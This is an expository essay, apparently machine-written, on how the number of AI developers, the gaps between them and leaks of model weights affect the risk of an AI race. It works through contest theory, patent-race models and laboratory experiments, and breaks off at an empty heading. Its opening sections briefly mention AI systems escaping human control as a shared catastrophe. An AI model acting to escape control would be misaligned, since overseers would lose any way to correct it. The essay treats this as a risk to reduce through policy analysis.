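# How the number of competitors affects risk in an AI race, and how leaks add competitors

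## The question and its basic concepts

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build a very capable AI system, or to stay ahead of rivals who are building one. According to a common argument, a race becomes more dangerous as more developers have a real chance of winning, because each has reason to hurry. On this view, leaks, theft and copying add to the danger by giving that chance to developers who had fallen behind, so secrecy and a small number of competitors are safety measures. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and thought that the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge.

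Each step of the argument can fail separately. The leader may already be going as fast as it can, so another rival would change nothing. A thief may have a copy of a system but lack the computers to build the next one. A small field also creates a different kind of danger, because it gives the winner a great deal of power. Testing these steps requires defining who counts as a rival. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. A viable contender is a developer whose chance of winning is high enough that it competes and its rivals respond to it.

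### What a developer gives up for speed

Careful development takes money and time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, say it includes data curation, system testing, research into social effects and technical work on reliability, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short on safety. A company that skips this work can use the same people and computers to build a more capable system. The temptation to do so depends on the value of being first. A first mover can keep its methods secret, tie customers to its product and buy up scarce chips, data and researchers. But late movers often do better in other industries, since they build on the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. If the same is true of AI, speed is less valuable and companies have less reason to skip safety work,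 which is why Askell and colleagues offer their analysis as a pessimistic case. They also suggest that the race may have no end, with companies continually competing to stay ahead. The pressure to hurry is then strongest when the gap between them is small.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a company holding a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. States face a similar trade-off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would leave less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind.

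Formal models reduce the race to a choice between safe and unsafe development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer gives up some of its payoff and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves faster. In the game from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe round brings 1 unit of progress, an unsafe round brings 1.5, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. A developer that is never safe thus ends an average race at 13.5 units, against 9 for one that always is. Within any single round, the unsafe choice gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. But at the end of the race, only the winner faces a risk of a setback, which grows with every unsafe round.

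### Why a disaster harms the losers too

Most of this literature concerns disasters that would harm every competitor, not only the one that causes them. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Coming second in the race would not protect a team from that. So Armstrong and colleagues gave every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, whichever team caused it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a single disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

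This makes the danger an externality, an effect of one party's choice that falls on others and that the party has no financial reason to consider. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 vehicles in 2018. The fault endangered pedestrians as well as the people who had bought the cars. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term hazard externality for the part of the catastrophe risk that a developer creates and ignores because it falls on others. Suppose three developers have equal stakes in the future of the industry. If one speeds up and makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, two thirds of the resulting expected loss to the industry falls on its rivals. The expected loss to the public is additional.

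### Two developers, two choices

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The outcome may be one that no player likes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a game in which two developers each decide whether to build a very powerful AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each has a 50% chance of winning. The winner's system may be safe, in which case one side gains and the other loses, or it may cause a disaster for both.

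The table uses illustrative payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for disaster. Each cell gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

| | 5% chance of disaster: B pauses | 5%: B builds | 20% chance of disaster: B pauses | 20%: B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

In the 5 percent case, if B pauses, A gets 5 by building and 0 by pausing. If B builds, A gets −4.5 by building and −14 by pausing. A does better by building either way, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore that both build, although both would be better off if both paused. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

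At a 20 percent chance of disaster, A still builds if B builds, because −18 is better than −26. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, since building alone brings −10. There are now two equilibria, one where both build and one where both pause, and A's choice depends on whether it trusts B to pause. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. With these payoffs, the game becomes a Stag Hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent, where the expected gain from winning alone equals the expected loss from disaster. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would be 1 percent.

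In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same division in a richer model, where two firms watch each other and decide when to stop. At low risk, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. At high risk, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their statements sound like the 20 percent case. A leak could matter a good deal in that case, because a developer that is willing to pause only if its rivals do loses its reason to pause when a new rival appears that will build regardless.

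### Risk that builds up over time

The table treats disaster as a single throw of the dice. Models in which the race takes time use a hazard rate instead, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up. If the rate is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. (It is a little under 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for April to destroy.)

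A fast race is therefore not necessarily a dangerous one. A race that gets through the same development in six months is exposed to risk for half as long, and is worse only if it more than doubles the average monthly rate of risk. For this reason, Gan separates two sources of danger. Having a model of a given capability in use adds danger with every month that passes, while training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds danger with every step forward. In Gan's calibration, slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more when they reach each level of capability. Without that learning, delay would only add months of exposure.

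### How a capability gets out

Most of what a developer has built sits in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of producing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with costs growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A thief who copies the weights avoids this cost. Distillation is a cheaper but less complete way to copy a model. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which requires access to the teacher's answers but not its weights.

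Leakage is any unintended transfer of a developer's weights, methods or capabilities to others. Diffusion also includes intended transfers, such as publishing a model's weights. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, and at lower cost, by building on what the leader revealed.

Stolen weights immediately give the thief all of the leader's current capability, but a thief without the staff and chips to train a successor will fall behind again as the leader advances. Leaked methods help a developer a lot if it has ample computing power, but little otherwise. Whether a leak creates a viable competitor therefore depends heavily on who receives it.

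### Number, viability and gap

Discussions of "more competitors" often conflate the number of projects, the number of viable contenders, and the gap between the leader and the project in second place. Suppose one of ten projects is two years ahead of the rest. It is the only viable contender and can take its time. If ten small start-ups join, the number of projects doubles, but the other two quantities stay the same. If the project in second place steals the leader's model weights, there are still ten projects, but two are now viable contenders and the gap between them is close to zero.

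A developer can also become a viable contender without changing the gap between first and second. For example, when two developers are already close together at the front, a third may use distillation to catch up with the runner-up.

It matters whether the number of competitors or the gap between them drives behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues treat the two separately, and when every team in their model knows the others' capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team. Askell and colleagues likewise expect that the further ahead a front-runner is in a perpetual race, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader with a strict lead may advance to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then wait for either safety research or its rival to catch up. If the gap drives behaviour, a leak to the runner-up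 does harm even when both firms were already viable contenders, and a count of competitors would miss that harm.

### Effort per developer, total effort and the chance of disaster

"More racing" is ambiguous too. It can mean that each developer tries harder, that developers together put in more effort, or that a disaster becomes more likely. These can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose two equal developers each put 50 units of effort into speed. Two more join, and each of the four puts in 35, perhaps because developers work less hard for a one-in-four chance at the prize than for a one-in-two chance. Let each unit of effort add 0.002 to a developer's cumulative hazard.

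| | Effort each | Total effort | Disaster, if every project adds danger | Disaster, if only the most advanced system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two developers** | 50 | 100 | 18% | 10% |
| **Four developers** | 35 | 140 | 24% | 7% |

With more competitors, each developer races less, but the industry as a whole races more. Whether this makes the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. If every project can independently cause a catastrophe, four moderate developers are more dangerous than two eager ones. The four are safer if the danger depends only on how advanced the leading system is, because none of them has pushed as far.

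Published models differ on whether the hazard comes from the leading firm alone or from every lab. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 papers, it depends only on the leader's technology, so a follower affects risk only by changing what the leader does. In Gan's model, every lab has its own hazard. When the hazard per lab is fixed, Gan finds that labs may devote a smaller share of their computing to research as more of them join, while total risk rises with the number of labs in every case calculated, from one lab to five. This is a numerical result for one set of assumptions, and Gan does not claim it as a general theorem.

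Speed and danger can also move in opposite directions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks.) Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the risk of doom can rise or fall, depending on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. In one version of the 2013 model, where each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the danger. So even if more competitors mean more effort, the effect on safety depends on what the effort goes into and whose effort is dangerous.

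### The order in which the ideas appeared

Economists developed most of these concepts before anyone applied them to AI. From 1967 they studied how much rivals spend in total competing for a prize. In 1979 and 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz related the structure of a market to the speed of its research. From 1983, Fudenberg and others, followed by Harris and Vickers, modelled firms that watch each other's progress, overtake, or give up when they fall too far behind. Work on whether free entry brings too many firms into a market dates from 1986. None of the patent-race models included a disaster shared by everyone, and the worst that could happen to a firm was losing its money.

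Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman released their paper in October 2013, and the journal version came out in *AI & Society* in 2016. Writers began to treat leakage as a source of new contenders from 2017. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) brought the subject to economists concerned with public policy, and papers on cooperation and on safe and unsafe development followed in 2019. In 2026 several economists returned to the old question of market structure, using models that include a shared catastrophe: Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh, in July and September; and Gan, in November. Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all take the number of developers as given and leave open how a leak might change it.

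## Total effort in contests with many players, from 1967

Economists began to study how much rivals spend on winning a prize because estimates of the harm done by monopolies looked too low. Tullock noted in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008) that study after study had found very small costs for practices that economists normally deplore. Those studies treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer, which moves money from customers to owners and destroys nothing. Tullock replied that people use up resources fighting over transfers. A burglary moves jewellery from one house to another, but burglars spend time and tools on stealing, and households spend money on locks. Tollison (2012) writes in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that transfers become social costs when people expend real resources to capture them.

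Economists call a gain of this kind a rent. Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that competitors together spend trying to win it. If three firms each spend 30 million lobbying for a licence worth 100 million, dissipation is 90 percent. For an AI race, the question is how this share changes when another competitor joins.

### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock proposed a contest success function, a formula that turns players' efforts into their chances of winning. If player i puts in effort x_i, its chance of winning is x_i^r divided by the sum of x_j^r over all n players. The exponent r determines how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. At r = 0 everyone has the same chance whatever they do. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, where someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning. When r is very large, even a small lead in effort makes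 victory close to certain.

Let the prize be worth V and let each unit of effort cost 1. Writing S for the sum of all the x_j^r, player i expects to gain V·x_i^r/S − x_i. A little more effort raises its expected winnings at the rate V·r·x_i^(r−1)·(S − x_i^r)/S² and its costs at the rate 1, so at the best choice that expression equals 1. Identical players all choose the same x in equilibrium, which makes S equal to n·x^r and reduces the condition to r(n−1)V/(n²x) = 1. It follows that:

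- effort per player = r(n−1)V/n²
- total effort = r(n−1)V/n

Each player has a 1/n chance of winning, so its expected gain is V/n minus its effort. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* (2007) that this gain equals V[n − r(n−1)]/n². If r exceeds n/(n−1), the gain is negative and a player would do better not to compete. The formulas therefore hold only up to r = 2 with two players, 1.5 with three and about 1.11 with ten. At these limits, total effort equals V.

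For the raffle case, r = 1:

| Players | Effort each | Total effort | Expected gain each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.01V |

As the number of players grows, each player's effort falls but total effort rises. Most of the rise comes from the first few players. The second player adds the most, because a lone player can win with almost no effort. The third adds 0.17V to the total, and the tenth adds 0.01V.

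The second player is also the only entrant who makes an existing player work harder. If a player's rivals put in a total of X to win a prize worth V, its best reply is to put in √(VX) − X, which rises until X reaches V/4 and then falls. With two players, each faces a rival effort of exactly V/4. A third player raises the rivals' total above V/4, so each player puts in slightly less.

This result depends on how common good luck is. In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues find that effort per player rises with the number of players if good luck is common enough, and falls if it is rare.

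Tullock's formula also assumes that a newcomer leaves the other players' odds relative to one another unchanged. Corchón considers this debatable and gives the example of a league in which team 1 always does better than team 2 in their two matches. Team 3 always loses to team 2, but half the time it beats team 1 twice. Team 1 would always win the league without team 3, but with team 3 in it, teams 1 and 2 each finish first half the time. A new AI developer could similarly shift the odds between two incumbents if it competes with one for customers or staff but barely competes with the other.

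### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. It is the limit of Tullock's contest as r goes to infinity. In equilibrium, players choose their bids at random, because a rival who could predict a bid would bid slightly more. Two identical players each pick a bid between 0 and the value of the prize, V, with every amount equally likely, so on average they spend V/2 each and V in total.

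Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that identical players spend the whole prize in expectation at any n of two or more. A third player lowers the average bid from V/2 to V/3 if all three compete in the same way, and total spending stays where it was. There are also equilibria in which the third player stays out half the time, or always, and total spending is the same in those too. (These are averages. In any one auction between two players, there is an even chance that the bids add up to more than the prize.)

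Whether an extra equal competitor raises total effort depends on how strongly effort determines who wins. In a raffle, going from two players to three raises the total by a third. In an all-pay auction, a third player adds nothing, because two players together already spend the full value of the prize. An AI race is presumably in between, since a company can spend the most on computing power and still choose the wrong research direction.

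### Which competitors are viable

Real competitors are unequal. Suppose that r = 1 and V = 1, and that each unit of effort costs player i an amount c_i, which is low for a developer with good researchers, cheap chips and advanced methods. Let S now stand for total effort. Player i's best choice satisfies (S − x_i)/S² = c_i, which gives x_i = S(1 − c_i·S). Adding this up over the m players who make any effort yields:

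- total effort S = (m−1) / (sum of the active players' costs)
- player i's chance of winning = 1 − c_i·S

Player i is active only if c_i·S is below 1. Otherwise its first unit of effort costs more than it brings in. A "viable contender" can therefore be defined precisely as a developer whose unit cost is below 1/S. Viability also depends on the rest of the field, because stronger rivals raise S and so lower the highest unit cost at which a developer can still compete.

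In the table below, a third project falls behind two others, and then its costs come down, as they might after a leak.

| Costs of the two in front | Third project's cost | Viable contenders | Front-runner's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

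When two equal projects lead, a third is viable only if its cost is below 2. A fall in its cost from 2.5 to 2.1 changes nothing, and adding a hundred more projects at 2.1 would also change nothing. Just below 2, the third project makes hardly any effort, so total effort barely changes. At 1.5, it has a 14 percent chance of winning, and total effort is 14 percent higher than it was with two projects. The effect of one more viable project therefore depends on how far its cost is below the limit.

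The last two rows show a more troubling case. One developer is far ahead, with an 80 percent chance of winning. When the third project's cost drops to 1, it becomes the new runner-up and forces the old one out. There are still two viable contenders, but total effort rises by two thirds and the leader works almost 40 percent harder. In this model, a player facing stronger opposition increases its effort if it has more than an even chance of winning and cuts back if it has less. A leak that narrows a large lead can thus speed up the leader even if the number of contenders stays the same.

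A head start also lowers total effort. Corchón considers two players with equal costs, one of whom would win with probability q if both tried equally hard. At a unit cost of 1, each puts in q(1−q)V, so total effort is 0.50V when q = 0.5 and 0.32V when q = 0.8. According to Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, laboratory studies of several kinds of contest support a "discouragement effect", in which weaker players cut back against a stronger one and total effort falls.

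### Removing the strongest player

Removing any active player lowers total effort in the raffle contest, but can raise it in the all-pay auction. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) considered a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible. They found that the politician can increase total spending by excluding the lobbyists who value the prize most, a result known as the exclusion principle.

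The bidding formulas in the 1996 paper show why. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the first player, 40 to the second and 38 to the third. These values can also stand for ability, since a player who gets more from the same effort behaves like one who values the prize more. The third player stays out. The first never needs to bid above 40, the most the second would bid, and it bids 20 on average. The second expects to lose most of the time, so it bids nothing 60 percent of the time and bids 8 on average. The average total is 28. If the first player leaves, the other two are almost evenly matched, and their average total is about 37.

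Having fewer players can therefore increase racing. If a dominant AI developer paused, merged with a company outside the field or was stopped by a regulator, those behind it might compete harder. Adding players can also reduce total effort. When one player at 100 faces a single challenger at 40, total effort is 28, but if there are two identical challengers at 40 and both compete, it drops to about 27. Raising the single challenger from 40 to 90 would increase the total to 85.5.

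The principle holds only in contests where effort largely determines who wins. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, makes clear that the principle also rests on a formula for the case where all competitors know what the prize is worth to each of the others. AI companies know much less than that about each other.

### Overspending in the laboratory

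In 30 raffle-type experiments that Sheremeta examined, participants spent on average 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount. One reason seems to be that people like to win. In an earlier experiment, Sheremeta had participants compete for money and then for no prize, and those who still spent something in the second contest had spent more in the first than those who spent nothing. Other explanations are mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than the other participants.

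In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) tested how group size affects spending. They gave each participant 1,200 points and had groups of two, four or nine compete repeatedly for a prize of 1,000 points. In equilibrium, each person should spend 250 points in a group of two, 188 in a group of four and 99 in a group of nine. But average spending per person hardly changed with group size, so groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize in total, compared with the 889 points that the theory predicts.

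The same experiment suggests why the error grows. In small groups, people who changed their spending between rounds tended to change it in the direction that earned them more. In larger groups, they were as likely to change it in the wrong direction as in the right one. Lim and colleagues also review three earlier studies in which spending per person generally did fall as the number of players rose, so the evidence on individual effort is mixed. Sheremeta considers the rise in total effort well supported.

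Adding a third player may also make it harder for rivals to keep their bids low. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, ran 25 rounds with a prize of 180 tokens, in groups of two or three. The equilibrium bid is 45 in a pair and 40 in a group of three, but actual bids were no lower in the larger groups. Some participants faced the same opponents throughout, and others met new ones at random each round. Keeping the same opponent lowered bids in pairs but made no difference in groups of three. Baik and colleagues think this is because someone with a single rival can answer high bids with high bids and low bids with low ones, whereas with two rivals, a bid meant to punish one also hurts the other.

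Experiments with modest sums are a poor guide to how much an AI company will spend, but they may better indicate whether companies will spend more or less than Tullock's formula predicts. If companies, like the participants, don't cut back as the number of competitors grows, total effort will rise faster than the formula implies. The results for two and three players matter more here than the nine-player result, because few companies can afford to build the most capable models.

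### When effort means cutting safety

Contestants don't get back the money they spend, even if they win, whereas a developer that skips safety work suffers for it only if there is a disaster.

The raffle contest can be adapted so that developers compete by skipping safety work. Let x_i be the amount of safety work that developer i skips, let the prize be worth 1, and let a disaster leave every developer with nothing. Suppose first that everyone's shortcuts add up, so that the chance of disaster is k times their total S. Developer i then expects (x_i/S)(1 − kS), which equals x_i/S − k·x_i. This is the payoff in Tullock's contest, with k as the unit cost. In equilibrium with n developers, total shortcuts are (n−1)/(nk), and the chance of disaster is (n−1)/n, the same as the share of the prize that players spend in the original contest.

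Now suppose only the winner's own shortcuts are dangerous. Developer i's expected payoff is then (x_i/S)(1 − k·x_i), and the same method puts the chance of disaster at (n−1)/(2n−1).

| Developers | Disaster, if all shortcuts add up | Each developer's contribution | Disaster, if only the winner's shortcuts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25 points | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 22 points | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 9 points | 47% |

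When every developer's shortcuts add to the danger, each developer becomes more careful as the field grows, although the total danger rises. When only the winner's shortcuts matter, each developer becomes less careful, because it suffers from its own shortcuts only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. The usual finding that each player's effort falls as the number of players grows therefore need not carry over from contests where players spend money to races where they sacrifice safety.

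These percentages are not forecasts. They assume that skipping safety work has no other cost, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, and that there is always more of it to skip. The value of k drops out for the same reason. If the technology became half as dangerous, developers would take twice as many shortcuts, and the risk would stay the same. In practice, each developer has a limited amount of safety work to skip. Suppose that skipping all of it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and that the risks from different developers add up. Two developers then skip everything, for a total risk of 20 percent. A third also skips everything, which raises the total to 30 percent but doesn't make the first two less careful, because they were already skipping all their safety work.

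The harm from an AI race can also be much larger than the prize. In a contest over money, rational players together spend no more than the prize on average, because any of them can drop out. People outside an AI race don't have that option, so their losses aren't limited in the same way. If the public's loss in a disaster would be 20 times the prize, a 50 percent chance of disaster means an expected public loss of ten times the prize.

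## Research spending in patent races, from 1979

Tullock's contest determines who wins a prize, but not when. The patent-race models that economists published from 1979 onward also include timing. In these models, firms spend money to make a discovery sooner, and the race ends at a random time, when the first firm succeeds.

Suppose spending x gives a firm a hazard rate h(x) of making the discovery. The first firm to make it wins a prize V, and the others get nothing. Let a be the combined hazard rate of the firm's rivals, and r the rate at which it discounts future money. The probability that the race is still open at time t is e^(−(a+h)t), and a prize won then is worth V·e^(−rt) today. Multiplying these two expressions together and by h, then integrating over all t, gives the firm's expected winnings, Vh/(a + h + r).

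The worked example below uses h = 2√x, so a firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. It also sets V = 1 and r = 0.05, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

### Paying once, at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays x once, at the beginning. Its expected profit is then Vh/(a + h + r) − x. The firm raises x until one more unit of spending brings in one more unit of expected winnings:

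V·h′(x)·(a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1

Here h′(x) is the extra hazard rate that one more unit of spending buys. Identical firms all choose the same x, so a = (n − 1)h. In the example h′ equals 2/h, and the condition becomes

2[(n − 1)h + r] = h(nh + r)²

With two firms, each firm's hazard rate h is 0.707 and each spends 0.125. With five, h falls to 0.562 and spending per firm to 0.079. But the combined hazard rate, nh, rises, so the average wait for the discovery, 1/(nh), falls by about half.

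Loury proved in general that once there are two or more firms, each further rival lowers spending per firm and brings the discovery forward. (The result on timing needs a stability condition, that the other firms cut back only slightly when one firm spends a little more.) In the example, the first rival raises spending per firm, because a firm on its own spends only 0.047. Without discounting, spending per firm would be (n − 1)/(2n²), which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of one half.

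### Paying until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one of Loury's assumptions in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply that reused his title. Their firms pay x per unit of time until one of them makes the discovery, and each may also pay a fixed amount F to enter. Expected profit is now (Vh − x)/(a + h + r) − F. Since F does not depend on x, it affects whether a firm enters but not how much it spends per unit of time afterwards.

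In the example, the best choice satisfies

2[(n − 1)h + r](2 − h) = h²

Adding rivals now makes each firm spend more. Each spends at a rate of 0.455 when there are two firms and 0.791 when there are five.

| Firms | Loury: spending per firm, paid once | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: spending rate per firm | Lee and Wilde: average wait | Lee and Wilde: expected total bill per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
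| 1 | 0.047 | 2.32 | 0.040 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.71 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.644 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.36 | 0.791 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A new rival makes a firm less likely to win in both models. In Loury's model, the same research still costs the firm the same amount but has a lower expected reward, so the firm does less of it. In Lee and Wilde's model, the new rival also shortens the time the firm expects to spend paying for research, so the expected cost falls along with the expected reward.

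That explains why spending need not fall. Spending rises because a firm gives up less by ending a more crowded race. Let W be the value to a firm of being in the unfinished race, leaving out the entry fee. Lee and Wilde's condition can then be rewritten as h′(x)·(V − W) = 1. A firm that wins gets V but gives up W, because the race is over. With two firms, W is 0.33, so winning now is worth 0.67 more than staying in the race. With five, W is 0.11 and the difference is 0.89.

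The contrast between the two models depends partly on what x measures, which is a sum of money for Loury and a rate of spending for Lee and Wilde. With more rivals, Lee and Wilde's firms spend faster but for a shorter time, and each firm's expected total spending falls from 0.17 with two firms to 0.09 with five (the table's last column, which ignores discounting). If careful testing takes a certain number of months however much money a developer has, the pace of spending matters more for safety than the total.

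### What the winner keeps

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), Reinganum considered running costs more realistic because a firm can stop its research once a rival holds the patent. She also let firms change their spending over time. With perfect patents, each firm again puts in more effort when it has more rivals.

Reinganum then allowed the losers to imitate the discovery at once and for free. The winner gets P_L and every imitator gets a smaller reward, P_F. Raising P_F makes firms work less hard, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the race has no deadline, her solution makes each firm's effort proportional to (P_L − P_F)·2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), where n is the number of firms. Going from two firms to five raises the fraction from 2/3 to 8/9. If each imitator receives a quarter of the winner's reward, each of five firms works exactly as hard as each of two would under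 perfect patents, where imitators get nothing.

Reinganum's result complicates the argument that leaks add rivals and so make developers hurry. If developers expect every breakthrough to leak, being first is worth less and they have less reason to hurry. A single unexpected theft adds a rival without changing much about the value of later breakthroughs, whereas routine copying lowers the reward for all of them. Reinganum gives an example in which imitation is free, rewards are equal and each firm's share of the market shrinks as more firms join. In that example, each firm puts in less effort when it has more rivals.

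Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in the existing product market lowers it relative to monopoly. They add that firms may do research too fast and take too few risks. Risks here are bold projects that may fail, so the finding does not imply that competition makes research safer. Loury likewise found that firms spend more than would be best for society, and that free entry can bring in too many firms.

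### When one firm is ahead

In the models so far, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, not on its earlier work, so no firm can be ahead. For that reason, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), denied that these games were races. In their own models, firms accumulate experience.

They began with a case in which the prize can support one firm but not two. If the leader can be sure of staying ahead, even a tiny head start drives its rival out. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever the other does. The follower therefore gains nothing by waiting and leaves at once, even if it might have won by luck.

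The follower may stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. In a race with several stages, it can do so by luck, by being the first to make a preliminary discovery. It can also do so through secrecy. In another model, firms see each other's progress one period late, so a follower can speed up and draw level before the leader reacts.

In a numerical example, the prize is worth 100. In each period a firm can take one step for 10, take two steps for 30, or give up. The leader is one step from the finish. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and an exact tie gives each an even chance.

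| Follower's distance behind | Leader's average spending | Follower's average spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| One step | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Two steps or more | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the firms are level, both pay for the expensive double step in the next period. A follower two steps behind gives up, so the leader can finish with cheap steps. When the gap is one step, each firm randomizes, taking the double step 40 percent of the time in equilibrium. They randomize because if the leader always took the cheap step, the follower would take the double step and catch up, but if the follower always took the double step, the leader would too.

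If a leak moved the second project from two steps behind to level, spending in the next period would rise sixfold, even though the number of projects would still be two. A leak that moved a project from five steps behind to two would change nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a larger prize makes firms compete over a wider range of positions, so the same leak could do more damage when the stakes are higher.

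In this model, secrecy may prevent the laggard from acquiring the leader's methods, but a laggard whose own progress is hidden has a reason to stay in the race. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, firms compete only when they are exactly level. A leader that guards its methods might therefore still want rivals to see how far ahead it is.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it in the first stage of the race at most. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) made progress uncertain. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. The follower can still catch up by luck, so the leader cannot relax completely.

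A laboratory experiment gives this some support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants at random and gave some of them a head start. Average effort was highest when the two players were level. This result can't safely be used to predict how an AI company with billions at stake would treat a rival two years behind, but in both the theory and the experiment the gap matters at least as much as the number of firms.

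### Competition and innovation in real industries

The best-known evidence from industry comes from *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues. They followed companies listed on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994 and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, so the graph is an inverted U.

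Their explanation resembles that of the multistage models. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to escape competition. A laggard can expect only to draw level with the leader, and if competition is strong, that brings little profit. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so industries tend to stay level and added competition mostly increases innovation. When competition is strong, level firms pull ahead quickly, which leaves more industries with one leader and a laggard that has little reason to innovate.

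Later work has not reliably confirmed the inverted U. Correa (2012) reanalysed the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States created a specialised court for patent appeals. Innovation rose with competition before the break, but there was no clear relation afterwards. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation in American data. *Innovation Rivalry* (2014) argues that an upright U, with research highest in very concentrated or very fragmented industries, can exist alongside the inverted one.

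None of these findings identifies the number of AI developers at which racing peaks. A thin profit margin is a poor proxy for the number of projects with a real chance of winning, since margins can be thin when two firms fight a price war and wide when ten divide up a market. Patents also measure useful inventions rather than haste, so an industry that produces fewer patents because its engineers have no time to test anything would appear to be racing less. At most, the evidence shows that rivalry affects leaders and laggards differently and that its overall effect varies by setting.

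### Which costs AI developers can still avoid

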